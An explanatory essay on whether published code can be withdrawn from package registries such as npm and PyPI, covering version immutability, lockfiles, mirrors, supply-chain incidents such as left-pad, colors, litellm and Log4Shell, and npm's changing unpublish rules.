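# Can published code be taken back? Package registries, their mirrors and the software that depends on them

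## What happens when code is published, and what would taking it back mean?

A package registry is a public service that stores named packages of code and lets anyone download them. Programmers rarely write everything their programs need, so they take ready-made code for dates, encryption or network requests from a registry. A tool on their own machine, the package manager, downloads and installs it. Two of the best-known registries are npm, for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index, or PyPI. npm describes its registry as a database of packages, each containing software and metadata (name, version number, author and so on). In 2026, PyPI said it held roughly 9.9 million releases. A release is one numbered version of a package, which programmers write as name@version, for instance example-package@0.0.1.

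Anyone with an account can add a package to either registry. Withdrawing it is harder, partly by design and partly because copies soon reach machines the author doesn't control.

### One release from start to finish

*Packaging Python Projects*, a tutorial for new authors in the Python Packaging User Guide, shows how to release a single function that adds one to a number. The tutorial uses a practice copy of PyPI, but the procedure on the real one is nearly the same.

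The author starts with a folder of source files and writes a short configuration file that gives the package's name, its version (0.0.1) and details such as the licence. A build tool packs the folder into two archives. One is a source distribution, which may need a build step on the user's machine. The other is a wheel, which an installer only has to unpack.

Next the author has to authenticate. PyPI accepts an API token, a long secret string that works like a password for programs. *PEP 694*, a proposal to redesign PyPI's upload system, explains that PyPI also issues short-lived tokens to automated build services that a project has registered as trusted (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022).

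An upload program then sends the archives to PyPI, one request per file. PyPI's *Upload API* specifies that each request must contain the file, the package's name and version, and a hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents; changing one byte of the file changes the hash. The first file to arrive for a new version creates the release and adds version 0.0.1 to PyPI's index, the list that installers consult. A user who types `pip install example-package` a moment later gets that version. Warsaw and colleagues note that because the files go live one at a time, a user who installs before the wheel arrives may receive the source archive instead.

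Publishing to npm works much the same way. The `npm publish` command packs the folder into one archive, may ask the author for a one-time password, and sends the archive to the registry with two hashes, which later installs use to check the download. According to npm, the archive includes every file in the folder by default, except those the author has excluded and a few kinds that npm omits automatically. A stray file of passwords can therefore be published with the code. npm also labels the new release "latest" unless the author chooses another label, and anyone who requests the package without naming a version gets the release labeled "latest".

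Publishing to npm normally takes effect immediately. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced an option to hold the archive in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. If the maintainer rejects it, npm removes it without publishing it. PyPI has no such queue. Warsaw and colleagues have proposed one, but their proposal was still a draft in July 2026.

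### The archive and the source repository

GitHub and npm store different things, though people often speak of them as if they were the same place. GitHub hosts source repositories, the working folders in which programmers keep their code and the history of every change. npm is a registry, which holds finished archives. On npm and PyPI, package maintainers build the archive themselves, on their own machine or on a build service, and the registry keeps no authoritative record of how they made it.

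It is hard to establish from outside how closely a published archive matches its source repository. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) studied 34,005 packages on npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. Depending on the registry, between 14.7 and 42.4 percent of packages had no valid link to a source repository. For packages with a usable link, the researchers tried to rebuild the archive from the source and compare it with the published one. Roughly 53 to 87 percent of completed rebuilds matched, ignoring differences in documentation and other files that never run. Most of the mismatches have ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool. *No Snake Oil* (2026) describes earlier comparisons of PyPI archives with their repositories, which also found that differences are common and not necessarily malicious.

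An author who wants to take code back has to delete both the GitHub repository and the release on npm or PyPI, because deleting one leaves the other in place. In the programming language Go, authors publish by tagging code in their own repository. Denbraver (2025), writing for the Open Source Security Foundation, explains that Go's proxy server also keeps a copy of each published module, which the author can't delete even after deleting the repository.

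### Who picks the release up

Many of a package's users are other packages. A dependent is a package or program that needs another one, directly or through a chain of other packages. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from npm. A library called modelina, which generates data models, needs the package json-schema-ref-parser at version `^11.1.0`. The caret makes this a version range, a rule that accepts any release within limits, in this case from 11.1.0 up to but not including 12.0.0. json-schema-ref-parser in turn needs a package called ono, with its own version range, so modelina depends on ono as well.

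Version ranges exist so that projects get fixes automatically, but they let in bad releases just as easily. *Maven-Lockfile* describes a side effect for Java programs, where two builds of the same project at different times may select different versions of packages deep in the dependency chain and behave differently. The developers may not know that anything has changed.

A lockfile prevents this. The package manager writes it to record the exact releases it chose, usually with their hashes. For the range `^11.1.0`, modelina's lockfile records 11.1.1 and the hash of that archive. As long as the project installs from the lockfile, it gets 11.1.1 and no newer release, and the package manager can check the downloaded archive against the recorded hash.

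Some installers never contact the registry because they download packages from a mirror or a caching proxy instead. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* defines a mirror as a whole or partial copy of a package index that people can use in place of the original. A caching proxy sits between installers and the registry and keeps a copy of whatever someone has requested through it. Organisations run them to speed up downloads, to work behind corporate firewalls, and to guard against unreliable connections. The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, has one for Python, and PSI's *Python* page lists among its advantages that packages, once downloaded, stay available even if they disappear from the internet. This helps scientists who have to rerun an analysis, but hinders authors who want to withdraw a release.

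### Why a version number works only once

npm states its rule with an example. If someone has ever published a package called "bob" at version 1.1.0, nobody can publish anything under that name at that version again, even after the author has unpublished it (npm's word for removing a release from the registry). An author who finds a mistake in 1.1.0 has to publish the correction under a new number. npm's stated reason is the security and stability of the people who depend on the package.

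Suppose a registry let an author replace the contents of bob@1.1.0. In projects with a lockfile, the hash would no longer match and the build would stop. Projects without one would install different code under the same name and version number, with no sign that anything had changed. Anyone who stole the author's password could also put harmful code into a version that people had trusted for years.

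GitLab, a code-hosting service whose customers can run private registries on it, accepts repeated uploads of the same version and serves the newest file. In a complaint titled *Install Python packages uploaded to PyPi Repository with same version*, a user reports that the installer expected one hash, got another, refused the package and warned that someone might have tampered with it. The installer can't distinguish an innocent re-upload from an attack, because it can only detect that the hashes don't match.

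PyPI adopted its version of the rule in stages. In January 2015, one of its developers changed the system to refuse any filename that an author had used before, including the names of deleted files, as announced in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* (Stufft, 2015). An author who later deleted a whole project to start again under the same name met this refusal and described it in *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*.

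That fixed the individual files, but an author could still add new files to an old release. Some projects did this to support a newer version of Python without issuing a new release. Someone with a stolen token could also have added a malicious file to an old, stable release, though PyPI knew of no case where this had happened. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced a rule that closed this gap for releases older than two weeks. The rule seemed likely to disrupt few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release came out.

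Registries need such rules even though hashes already expose a changed file, because many users have neither hashes nor lockfiles, as a participant in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* pointed out. A rule at the registry covers everyone who installs from there, not only people who recorded a hash beforehand.

Registries promise more firmly to keep a release unchanged than to keep it available. Repeatable builds need both, since a lockfile that points to a missing archive is useless to anyone without another copy. npm lets authors unpublish some releases, under conditions it tightened after the removal of a small package called left-pad broke builds across the web in 2016. When those conditions rule out unpublishing, npm recommends deprecation, which attaches a warning to the release but leaves it in place. PyPI never removes a project merely because its owner has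 abandoned it, because it holds that uploaded files "hold inherent historical value". So when an author can't remove a release, that is often by design.

### Four meanings of taking back

"Taking back" a release can mean four quite different things, and an author may get one of them without the others.

The most modest form of taking code back is to stop new installs. A registry can largely do this by removing the release. An installer that then requests it from the registry gets an error or another version that the project allows. Many registries also offer a milder measure called yanking, which hides a release from new installs but leaves it available to projects that name its exact version. Neither measure stops installs from a mirror or caching proxy that still holds the release.

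Removing the existing copies takes more work. By the time the author reacts, the archive may be on laptops and build servers, in mirrors and proxies, and inside finished programs. Deleting it from the registry doesn't erase those copies. The author would have to find everyone who holds one and persuade them to delete it, and a registry's download count doesn't identify who they are.

Uninstalling a package doesn't reverse what its code did on the machines where it ran. The code may have changed settings, deleted files or sent data elsewhere. It can also run without the user opening the program. Installing from a source distribution can involve a build step on the user's machine, and the same participant in the PyPI discussion pointed out that even resolution, the stage at which the installer works out which versions fit together, can download and execute code. Each affected machine has to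 be repaired individually, and its owner has to know that it is affected. A lockfile helps a little, because it shows which projects selected the release.

The last meaning of taking code back is making disclosed information secret again, which no registry can do. Anyone who has read a file may still know what was in it after it is removed. If the file contained a password, the author can change it, which makes the disclosed password useless but not secret. A customer's medical record or a company's unpublished algorithm can't be replaced in this way.

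How much of this matters depends on what went wrong. If the add-one function contains a bug, releasing a corrected version and stopping new installs of the faulty one will usually be enough. If the author left a working password in the same archive, a single download by the wrong person before the deletion is enough to cause harm. The registry's download records can't show whether anyone who downloaded the archive read the file, so the author has to change the password in any case.

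## How does a release reach machines its publisher has never heard of?

A registry sends out a release only when an installer requests it. Many of these requests come from people and build servers that asked for a different package. That package depends on the release, so the package manager requests it too after dependency resolution.

### One new release, two applications

Suppose package A formats dates, and its newest release is 1.2.0. Library B uses A and declares the version range `^1.2.0`, which covers 1.2.1 but not 2.0.0. A web shop and a newsletter service both use B, though the developers of these applications have never heard of A. Only the web shop's developers keep a lockfile.

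At nine on Monday morning, A's author publishes 1.2.1. Five minutes later, the newsletter's build server installs the service from scratch. The service needs B, and B requires A at `^1.2.0`, so the package manager picks the highest version of A in that range, which is now 1.2.1. For each package, npm installs the package's own dependencies, downloads and unpacks the archive, and then runs any installation scripts the package specifies (Sejfia and Schäfer, 2022, *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages*). A's new code can therefore be running on the newsletter's server within minutes of publication, without any action by B's author or any code change by the newsletter's developers.

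The shop rebuilds at the same moment and gets A 1.2.0, because its lockfile specifies that release. It will keep getting 1.2.0 until someone regenerates the lockfile, perhaps months later and for an unrelated reason.

B's author may keep a lockfile too, but it covers only B's own development and testing. When someone installs B from the registry, the package manager resolves the dependency again from the range B declares. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of a 2026 attack on a Python package, likewise notes that lockfiles protect a library's builds but not its users.

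The caret range relies on a convention called semantic versioning, in which an author raises the first number of a version only for changes that could break other people's programs. But A's author picks that number, and anyone who steals the author's password can pick it too.

How often projects accept new releases automatically depends on the language. Ringland and Wetter report in *After the Advisory* that about three quarters of the dependency requirements on npm use a caret or a tilde, which works like a caret but allows a narrower range. On Maven Central, the main registry for Java, more than 99 percent of requirements name a single version, and the build nearly always uses that version. If A and B were Java packages, neither application would receive 1.2.1 until somebody edited a requirement.

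In January 2022 the developer of the npm package colors deliberately published several releases that broke programs using it. More than 100,000 packages depended on colors at the time. The first bad release had a version number that marked it as unstable, so few packages resolved to it. A few hours later the developer published 1.4.1, and almost every package that accepted the 1.4 series immediately resolved to that version. Around half of the dependents had a bad release in their dependency graph at some point. npm removed the bad releases less than 72 hours after the first one appeared, and the dependents still affected then resolved to safe versions again.

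Without waiting for npm, maintainers of just over 1 percent of the affected packages published new releases during those hours. Ringland and Wetter show that this protected 43 percent of the affected packages, because version ranges further along the dependency chain picked up the repairs. Their figures describe which version an install would have selected at a given hour, not how many people installed it.

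### Bots, build servers and containers

The shop's lockfile keeps 1.2.1 out only until a person or, often, a program updates it. Update bots such as Dependabot and Renovate watch a project's dependencies and propose a change when a newer release appears. A developer may approve the change, or the project's settings may let the bot merge it once the tests pass. But a build server has to install 1.2.1 to run the tests, so A's new code can run there before any of the shop's developers has read the proposal.

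Build servers do continuous integration, which means they build and test a program automatically after every change. Many builds start on an empty machine and install every dependency again, so an active project may fetch the same packages dozens of times a day. The servers also tend to store passwords and tokens, since they often publish the finished program.

In March 2026, attackers published two releases of litellm, a Python library for calling AI language models, that contained code for stealing credentials. In one, version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran during installation. FutureSearch points out that a build server that installed it was compromised even if the build never started the application. The attackers had probably got in by a similar route. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its automated builds. According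 to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed an API token, and the harmful releases followed.

A container image is a snapshot of a program and everything it needs to run, ready to start on any server. If the newsletter's developers build an image on Monday morning, it will still contain A 1.2.1 after the registry removes that release, because starting the image doesn't involve the registry. An image can also keep a bad release out. People running LiteLLM's official image, which had its dependencies pinned to exact versions, escaped the attack.

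Some copies don't appear in any dependency list, so a search for dependents misses them. A developer may paste A's source code into another project, or a build tool may merge A and the program that uses it into one file. JFrog's *Log4j Vulnerability Alert* describes a search for one vulnerable library inside the packages on Maven Central, not just in their dependency lists, and reports hundreds of exposed packages.

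### How many installs can one bad release reach?

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

installs exposed = download rate × exposure window × share of installs that resolve to the new release

The exposure window is the time between the publication of a harmful release and its removal from the registry. If a package had 70 million downloads a week, or about 417,000 an hour, the registry would serve about 833,000 downloads in a two-hour window. If 10 percent of those were of the harmful release, it would be downloaded about 83,000 times. These figures are hypothetical, but the download rate is realistic. Sejfia and Schäfer mention chalk, an npm package that colours text in a terminal, which had almost 89 million downloads a week when they wrote.

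The litellm package normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. According to PyPI, the harmful releases in the litellm attack were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. At the normal rate, the package would have had about 258,000 installs in that time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the harmful releases, or about 46 percent of that total, which is within its own estimate of 40 to 50 percent.

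PyPI's staff could have shortened the window, but the first report of malware didn't arrive until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If the downloads came at an even rate, about 62,000 had happened by then. Users control the share and can lower it with lockfiles or a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore very new releases.

Published figures for this attack disagree. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's notice also gave a window of about 40 minutes. FutureSearch and PyPI differ mostly on the length of the window, since their counts imply fairly similar rates of about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, respectively. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because PyPI quarantined the releases itself and published its timeline after FutureSearch's analysis appeared.

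FutureSearch also found that 88 percent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on litellm accepted the harmful versions. Most of these set a minimum version and no maximum. Yet fewer than half of litellm installs fetched a harmful version. Lockfiles explain at least part of the gap. FutureSearch found that downloads of safe versions tended to come from uv, an installer that people often use with a lockfile, while downloads of the harmful ones tended to come from pip.

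None of these download figures is a count of people. A mirror that copies every new release adds a download, and so does a bot that fetches packages to scan them for malware. A project that rebuilds forty times in a day without a local cache adds forty. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025), a study of Java downloads, warns that downloads are events, not installs or separate applications. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports 9.8 trillion downloads across four large registries in 2025, more than a thousand for every person alive, and notes that redundant and synthetic traffic inflates the total. FutureSearch's claim that 23,142 downloads through pip represent 23,142 infected environments is therefore too precise.

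Download counts overstate the number of people who fetched a release, but they can also miss machines that received it indirectly. A caching proxy may download a release once and then serve it to a thousand machines in the same company, and a single image built during the exposure window can run on any number of servers.

### How many packages have a large reach?

Few packages could cause an incident like this, because most have almost no dependents. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, mapped the dependencies between all 676,539 packages on npm as of April 2018. Only about 24,500, fewer than 4 percent, had ten or more dependents, counting indirect ones. The top five each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents. An author who deletes their first package the day after publishing it will usually inconvenience nobody.

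Installing the average npm package brought in about 80 others, up from a handful in the registry's early years, because each new direct dependency came with its own dependencies. A typical project therefore relies on dozens of packages its developers didn't choose, and these are disproportionately the popular ones, even though a typical package has few dependents. However, Zimmermann and colleagues mapped dependencies between package names and ignored versions. They counted a dependent that accepted only an old release of a package the same as one that took every update, so their figures are an upper bound on how far a bad release would spread.

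More recent work resolves actual versions. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) drew 1.5 million package names at random from a September 2023 snapshot of npm and discarded about 400,000 that were no longer available or were only stubs. For each of the remaining 1,077,946 packages, they took the default or latest stable version, used a Google service to work out its complete dependency network, and checked the packages in that network against two public databases of known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability in 232,836 of the networks (21.6 percent).

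The researchers found about 1,500 distinct vulnerabilities, and 23 of them made up half of the 2.15 million instances. The most common one affected 24,882 packages.

The 21.6 percent figure may be too high as a measure of danger. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at which packages a project includes, not which code it runs, so a project may contain a vulnerable function and never call it. They also note that dropping the unavailable packages may have tilted the sample towards active ones. The study covers packages on a public registry, which leaves out the private applications that companies build from them. The figure is still good evidence of how far code spreads, because a package that carries an old vulnerability would have carried a malicious release through the same chain if its version range accepted it.

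### Why a fix spreads more slowly than a fault

Robinson and colleagues found that many packages still resolved to vulnerable versions, even though 83.1 percent of the vulnerabilities they studied had a fix before a public database listed them. One reason is that a version range pulls in a fix automatically only if it accepts the fix's version number, and maintainers often ship fixes in a major new version. If A's author repairs a flaw in 2.0.0, B's range of `^1.2.0` excludes the repair. An attacker, by contrast, can choose a version number that as many ranges as possible accept.

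Pinning adds to the delay. The shop's lockfile in the example kept out whatever was in 1.2.1, but if 1.2.1 repairs a flaw in 1.2.0, the same lockfile keeps that flaw in place. A harmful new release can spread within minutes through open version ranges, while an old faulty one can remain for years wherever nobody has made a change.

The best-documented case is Log4j, a Java library that programs use to write log messages. On 9 December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, soon known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker run code on other people's servers. A patched version appeared almost at once, but it took several attempts to fix the flaw completely. Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central and first reported that the flaw affected 35,863 packages, more than 8 percent of the registry. It lowered the number to just over 17,000, or about 4 percent, after a correction to the official description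 narrowed the flaw to the log4j-core component. Even the lower figure is far above that of the median vulnerability, which affects less than 0.1 percent of Maven Central.

Most of these packages didn't use Log4j directly. In Google's first, larger count, it was more than one level down in over 80 percent of cases, most often five levels and sometimes as many as nine. Java packages normally name one exact version of each dependency, so a fix has to move up the chain one package at a time. The maintainer of the package that uses Log4j directly publishes a release that requires the fixed version, then the next maintainer publishes one that requires that release, and so on up to the application. One inactive maintainer can delay the fix for every package further up the chain. An application's developers can sometimes force the fixed version for their whole project, but only if the packages in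 between work with it.

Google counted a package as fixed once its maintainers had published a newer release without the flaw. Within a week, 13 percent were fixed, a figure based on the larger first count. About 25 percent were fixed after ten days. More than six months after the disclosure, Ringland and Wetter put the share at around 40 percent. That was fast for Java, and the flaw had made headlines worldwide. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), a study of how Java vulnerabilities are disclosed and fixed, found that when flaws became public before a patch existed, maintainers took 78 days to respond to critical flaws and 151 days to respond to low-severity ones.

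A fixed release helps only those who install it. In the first weeks after the disclosure, nearly half of all Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. In 2025 the share was about 13 percent, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Sonatype calculated the 2025 figures from Maven Central's records and found that the share ranged from 8 percent in France and Brazil to 29 percent in India. Some of these downloads surely came from automated builds that fetch the same file repeatedly, so they don't amount to 40 million exposed systems. But they show that many builds were still configured to download a version with a notorious flaw nearly four years after the fix.

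Sonatype attributes the continued use of vulnerable versions mostly to ordinary habits. Developers pin a version, copy the build file to the next project and never revisit it, or the library arrives through another package and no team considers itself responsible. Sometimes the upgrade itself is hard. The Java library commons-lang 2.6 has a flaw that can crash a program, and moving to the repaired 3.x series means rewriting the code that uses it. In the months after the fix came out, more than 99 percent of the downloads Sonatype counted for that component were still of the vulnerable version.

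Removing the vulnerable Log4j releases from Maven Central would have stopped new downloads from there, and the idea came up. In early 2022, ITPro quoted an objection that removal might do more harm than leaving the releases available, because some users have legitimate reasons, and occasionally a legal duty, to build older software.

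## Why did npm restrict deletion after the left-pad episode?

Until March 2016, npm let authors remove any of their releases at any time, even if many other packages depended on them. It changed its rules after one programmer unpublished 273 packages in an afternoon and thousands of projects stopped building.

### A dispute over the name "kik"

The programmer, Azer Koçulu, had published a package called kik. Kik, a messaging app company, wanted the name for a package of its own. Techdirt's *Namespaces, Intellectual Property, Dependencies And A Big Giant Mess* reprints the emails. A patent agent at Kik asked Koçulu to rename his package, and he declined. The agent replied that if he released a project called kik, the company's trademark lawyers would be "banging on your door", and asked whether compensation might change his mind. Koçulu crudely told him to go away. The company's head of messenger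 later apologised for Kik's wording, according to *How one developer just broke Node, Babel and thousands of projects*, a news report from that week.

Kik then appealed to npm, Inc., the company that ran the registry, and npm gave Kik the name. In its account of the episode, npm denies that trademark law determined its decision. Its policy on disputed names was to give users the package they expect, and it thought that many people who typed `npm install kik` would expect the messaging company's code. The transfer alone would not have broken any software, because Koçulu's releases would have stayed on the registry and Kik would have published its own code under a new major version, which ordinary version ranges don't accept.

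Koçulu concluded that npm was "someone's private land where corporate is more powerful than the people", and removed everything he had there. It is less clear how much notice he gave. npm wrote that he didn't warn the developers of dependent projects. In *left-pad*, Koçulu (2024) recalls that he asked npm to remove his packages, set no deadline, and received a script from npm that removed them all at once. Both accounts can be true, since he could have told npm without telling those developers. But npm didn't mention the request or the script in its account, so both rest on Koçulu's own account, which he published eight years later.

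He also says he couldn't have known how much his packages mattered, because npm showed no usage figures. npm did have a monthly download count for left-pad, which the press quoted within hours, but it wouldn't have shown him which projects the downloads came from.

### Why an identical replacement didn't help

Koçulu ran the script on Tuesday 22 March 2016. One of the packages it removed was left-pad, 11 lines of code that lengthen text by adding spaces or zeros on the left, so that 7 becomes 007. Left-pad had almost 2.5 million downloads in the previous month. Many developers relied on it without knowing, because other packages they used depended on it.

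Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time, npm began to see hundreds of failed requests a minute. Within ten minutes another developer, Cameron Westland, published a functionally identical left-pad under the same name. npm doesn't let anyone reuse a version number, so he released it as 1.0.0. The failures continued because Babel, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into older forms, and the text editor Atom both relied on a package called line-numbers. That package required exactly left-pad 0.0.3, a version number no new release could use.

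The maintainer of line-numbers could have published a release that accepted left-pad 1.0.0, but packages further up the chain would also have needed changes if their version ranges excluded that release. For a quicker fix, npm consulted Westland and then restored the original 0.0.3 to the registry from a backup, a step it called unprecedented. It announced the plan at 4:05 and finished at 4:55, about two and a half hours after the failures began.

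Programs that were already built kept running, because only installs and builds failed. A commenter on Techdirt's article pointed out that many projects were unaffected because they kept local copies of their dependencies.

Koçulu had released left-pad under an open-source licence, which let anyone republish the code. Unpublishing it didn't cancel that permission, so npm could restore the package against his wishes. Under npm's terms of service, an author who publishes a package also gives npm a special licence to distribute it, which ends once the last copy has left npm's systems. Any open-source licence may continue after that, and may allow npm to distribute the code again.

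Laurie Voss, npm's chief technology officer, acknowledged that restoring left-pad served npm's users but went against one author's wishes, and wrote that "we picked the needs of the many". Koçulu doesn't seem to have fought the decision. By his account, he handed his source repositories to volunteers the same day.

### The rules of March 2016

npm announced new rules about a week later. ADTmag's *After npm JavaScript Package Fiasco, Firm Changes Policy, Says 'We're Sorry'* (2016) reported the change on 30 March.

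Under the policy npm published, an author could still unpublish a release less than 24 hours old without asking anyone. After that, the unpublish command failed, and the author had to write to npm's support staff, who checked whether removing the release would break any other installs. If it would, they refused. The author could then hand the package to somebody else or persuade the maintainers of dependent packages to change their requirements.

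npm illustrated the check with an invented author, Supreet, who wants to delete version 1.0.0 of a plugin because it has serious bugs. Most of its dependents accept `^1.0.0`. Supreet publishes a repaired 1.0.1, which satisfies all of the dependents, and support then deletes 1.0.0. left-pad 0.0.3 would have failed the same check, because line-numbers accepted nothing else. InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* likewise concluded that the new rules would have stopped Koçulu.

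Authors could correct accidents in the first 24 hours, but they couldn't keep what they had published secret. In another of npm's examples, an employee called Tef publishes his company's private package by mistake and unpublishes it within minutes. He spends the rest of the evening resetting passwords because he has to treat the contents as disclosed. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand mirrors copied each public package within two or three seconds, and that npm couldn't make their owners delete their copies.

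A separate rule restricted the reuse of removed packages' names. After Koçulu removed his packages, other developers quickly took over the names, some with copies of the original code and some with dummy packages to keep attackers out. They acted in good faith, but npm had no rule to stop an attacker from doing the same. Sven Slootweg, a critic quoted by Techdirt, warned that an attacker who took left-pad's name could have infected thousands or even millions of users with a single release. From March 2016, npm therefore replaced any fully removed package with a placeholder, and anyone who wanted the name had to ask npm support.

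The dependents check covered only packages on the public registry, so it missed companies' private programs. npm gives the example of superfoo, an old package that no published package depends on but that a consultancy has used for years. When the author insists on removing it, npm's support staff deprecate it instead. The consultancy sees the warning and republishes the code under another name, so its programs keep working. This outcome depends on support choosing deprecation, because the written rule would have allowed deletion.

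### Protest packages

Within days of the announcement, some developers published packages that depended on every other package in the registry, so that each of those had at least one dependent. npm announced in *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) that it would remove the new packages that evening, 30 March. It said they broke its terms of use because they did nothing except depend on other packages. Installing one would most likely fail, and a successful install could fill the user's disk.

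npm also argued that the protest couldn't have worked, because such packages weren't valid dependents and wouldn't have made it impossible to unpublish anything. That was a safe assurance while support staff decided each case and could disregard a package with no purpose.

### npm deletes 102 packages by mistake

The 2016 rules limited what authors could remove, but not what npm's staff could remove. On 6 January 2018, a spammer published a package with a description copied from a legitimate developer, floatdrop. npm's spam filter linked the two, and an employee removed floatdrop's account and all 102 of the developer's packages without looking further. Some of these packages had many dependents, and installs of those dependents began to fail.

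In its incident report, npm wrote that staff recognised the mistake within a minute and began to repair it immediately, though its timeline shows that the account was restored 41 minutes after the deletion. Most of the packages were back after about an hour and a half. Eleven took longer because other users had published new packages under the same names in the meantime. npm left a placeholder when it deleted a package at its author's request, but not when it deleted one as spam.

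Ten of the 11 new packages were exact copies of the missing code, and the other contained text from the Bible. None was harmful, but an attacker could have taken over a deleted name in the same way to reach the software that depended on it. npm decided to stop anyone except its own staff and the original publisher from reusing a deleted name for 24 hours. The delay also gave staff time to reverse a mistaken deletion before anyone else could take the name.

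The report also explains why npm thinks a registry should rarely delete anything. Removing a package can harm the software that depends on it, and doesn't really make the package "go away" because of the "large global network of mirrors and caches".

Even so, npm saw legitimate reasons to delete packages. Many people wanted to remove test packages, and others had published private code by accident. Such requests took up most of the support team's time in a typical week.

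### From 24 hours to 72, and the criteria of 2020

The limit was still 24 hours when npm wrote that report, and had risen to 72 by January 2020. The manual for version 5.8.0 of npm's command-line tool, reproduced in Debian's *npm-unpublish* (2019), gives 24 hours, and npm's manual for version 6.5.0 gives 72.

On 30 January 2020, npm (2020) relaxed the rules for older packages. Removing them was the most common request to support, so npm built the routine staff used to decide these requests into the registry. An author could now unpublish a package of any age without asking, provided that no public package depended on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and it had only one owner. npm chose 300 from experience. It added the single-owner condition out of caution, because no employee would review the decision. The three conditions still apply.

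Packages less than 72 hours old had to meet only the first condition, that no public package depended on them. The 2016 announcement had set no such condition for releases in their first 24 hours.

The download limit gives private users some protection, because their installs count towards the 300 even though their programs aren't on the registry. But a small consultancy might install superfoo only 50 times a week, or its caching proxy might download the package once and serve that copy to everyone in the office. Under the 2020 rules, superfoo's author could then delete it without anyone at npm considering deprecation instead.

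### The "everything" package

The automatic check created another problem because it counted even dependents that served no purpose. On 29 December 2023, a group of developers published a new version of `everything`, a joke package meant to install every public package on npm.

*The package that broke npm (accidentally)*, written by one of the developers, describes how they built `everything`, a package that depended on every other package on npm. npm allowed at most 800 dependencies per package, so the group divided more than 2.5 million packages among 3,246 small ones that listed them as dependencies. They grouped the small packages under five larger ones and made `everything` depend on those five. Each dependency had the version range `*`, which accepts any release. Every release therefore had a dependent, so npm stopped letting authors unpublish anything.

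The group hadn't intended this and couldn't undo it. According to SC Media (2024), the packages formed a circle of dependencies, so npm wouldn't let the group unpublish everything either. It was a holiday week, and GitHub, which by then ran npm, first replied on 2 January. GitHub removed the group's packages after finding that the project broke its rules against disrupting other users. It then said authors could again unpublish packages that met the criteria.

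The everything package had only 224 downloads by 3 January, but it blocked removals across the registry because npm's removal check counts declared dependencies rather than actual use.

SC Media also lists earlier packages of this kind. In 2012, one called hoarders depended on all 20,000 or so modules then on npm. In January 2023, npm removed another, no-one-left-behind, but more than 33,000 of its subpackages remained.

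Evan Boehs, a member of the group behind the "everything" package, pointed out that an attacker could exploit the same rule. If someone accidentally published a package containing sensitive information, the attacker could stop them from deleting it by publishing one small package that depended on it. The author could still ask support to remove it, but the information would stay available while they waited.

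Members of the group suggested that npm stop counting dependents that use `*`. An attacker could get around this by writing `>=0.0.0`, which accepts practically the same releases, so npm would still have to judge whether a dependent was genuine, as its staff had done in 2016. Matt Lucock, a critic of the project, defended the unpublish rules as necessary and thought the group was blaming npm for abuse the group itself had committed.

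### The author's control and other people's reliance

npm didn't deny that authors have a claim to remove their code. Its 2016 announcement accepted that developers feel they own their work and that being able to remove it is part of owning it. It argued that npm had to balance this against the benefit to everyone else.

Koçulu had a reasonable case, since someone who shares a package for free hasn't promised to supply it forever. He also had a grievance against npm, and the new rules would have made him leave his packages on a platform he no longer trusted. npm could still reassign an author's package name, and the author could no longer protest by withdrawing their other packages. Techdirt accepted that npm may decide how people use its platform, but criticised it for settling the dispute with little explanation and no apparent way for Koçulu to appeal.

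Others blamed the developers who relied on left-pad. The programmer David Haney, whom Techdirt quotes, was amazed that developers installed a package for something they should be able to write in five minutes. Techdirt suggested that developers copy such small functions into their own programs. That would have protected line-numbers, but developers who didn't know they relied on left-pad couldn't have copied it. Copied code also doesn't get fixes automatically.

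One argument for the dependents is that one person's decision stopped the work of thousands who had no part in the quarrel. Another is that unpublishing left-pad couldn't bring the code back under Koçulu's control, since he had already given everyone permission to copy it. A replacement was on the registry within ten minutes. Techdirt favoured letting authors abandon a package that others can depend on, but not delete it.

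For a package like left-pad, the dependents have a better argument than the author, who can stop working on it, hand it over or deprecate it. npm calls deprecation "a good compromise between reliability and author control". The case for deletion is stronger when private code or customer records are released by accident, because their owner never meant to let anyone copy them and every further download may do harm. In its advice on private data, npm said that support would "happily" remove such material even after the first 24 hours, but that this was "entirely a cosmetic change" because of the mirrors. Removal is slightly more useful than that, since it at least stops people from finding the material on npm.

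## What can a publisher delete today on npm, PyPI and other registries?

On PyPI, an owner can delete any release at any time, however many programs need it. On npm, an owner can delete a package only if no other package on the registry depends on it. Maven Central doesn't let owners delete anything.

### npm

npm still applies the conditions of 2020. In the first 72 hours after publishing a new package, the author can unpublish it if no other package in the public registry depends on it. Later, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads over the last week.

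An author can remove one version of a package or all of them at once. Removal can't be undone on npm. The version number can't be reused, and an author who removes every version has to wait 24 hours before publishing under that name again.

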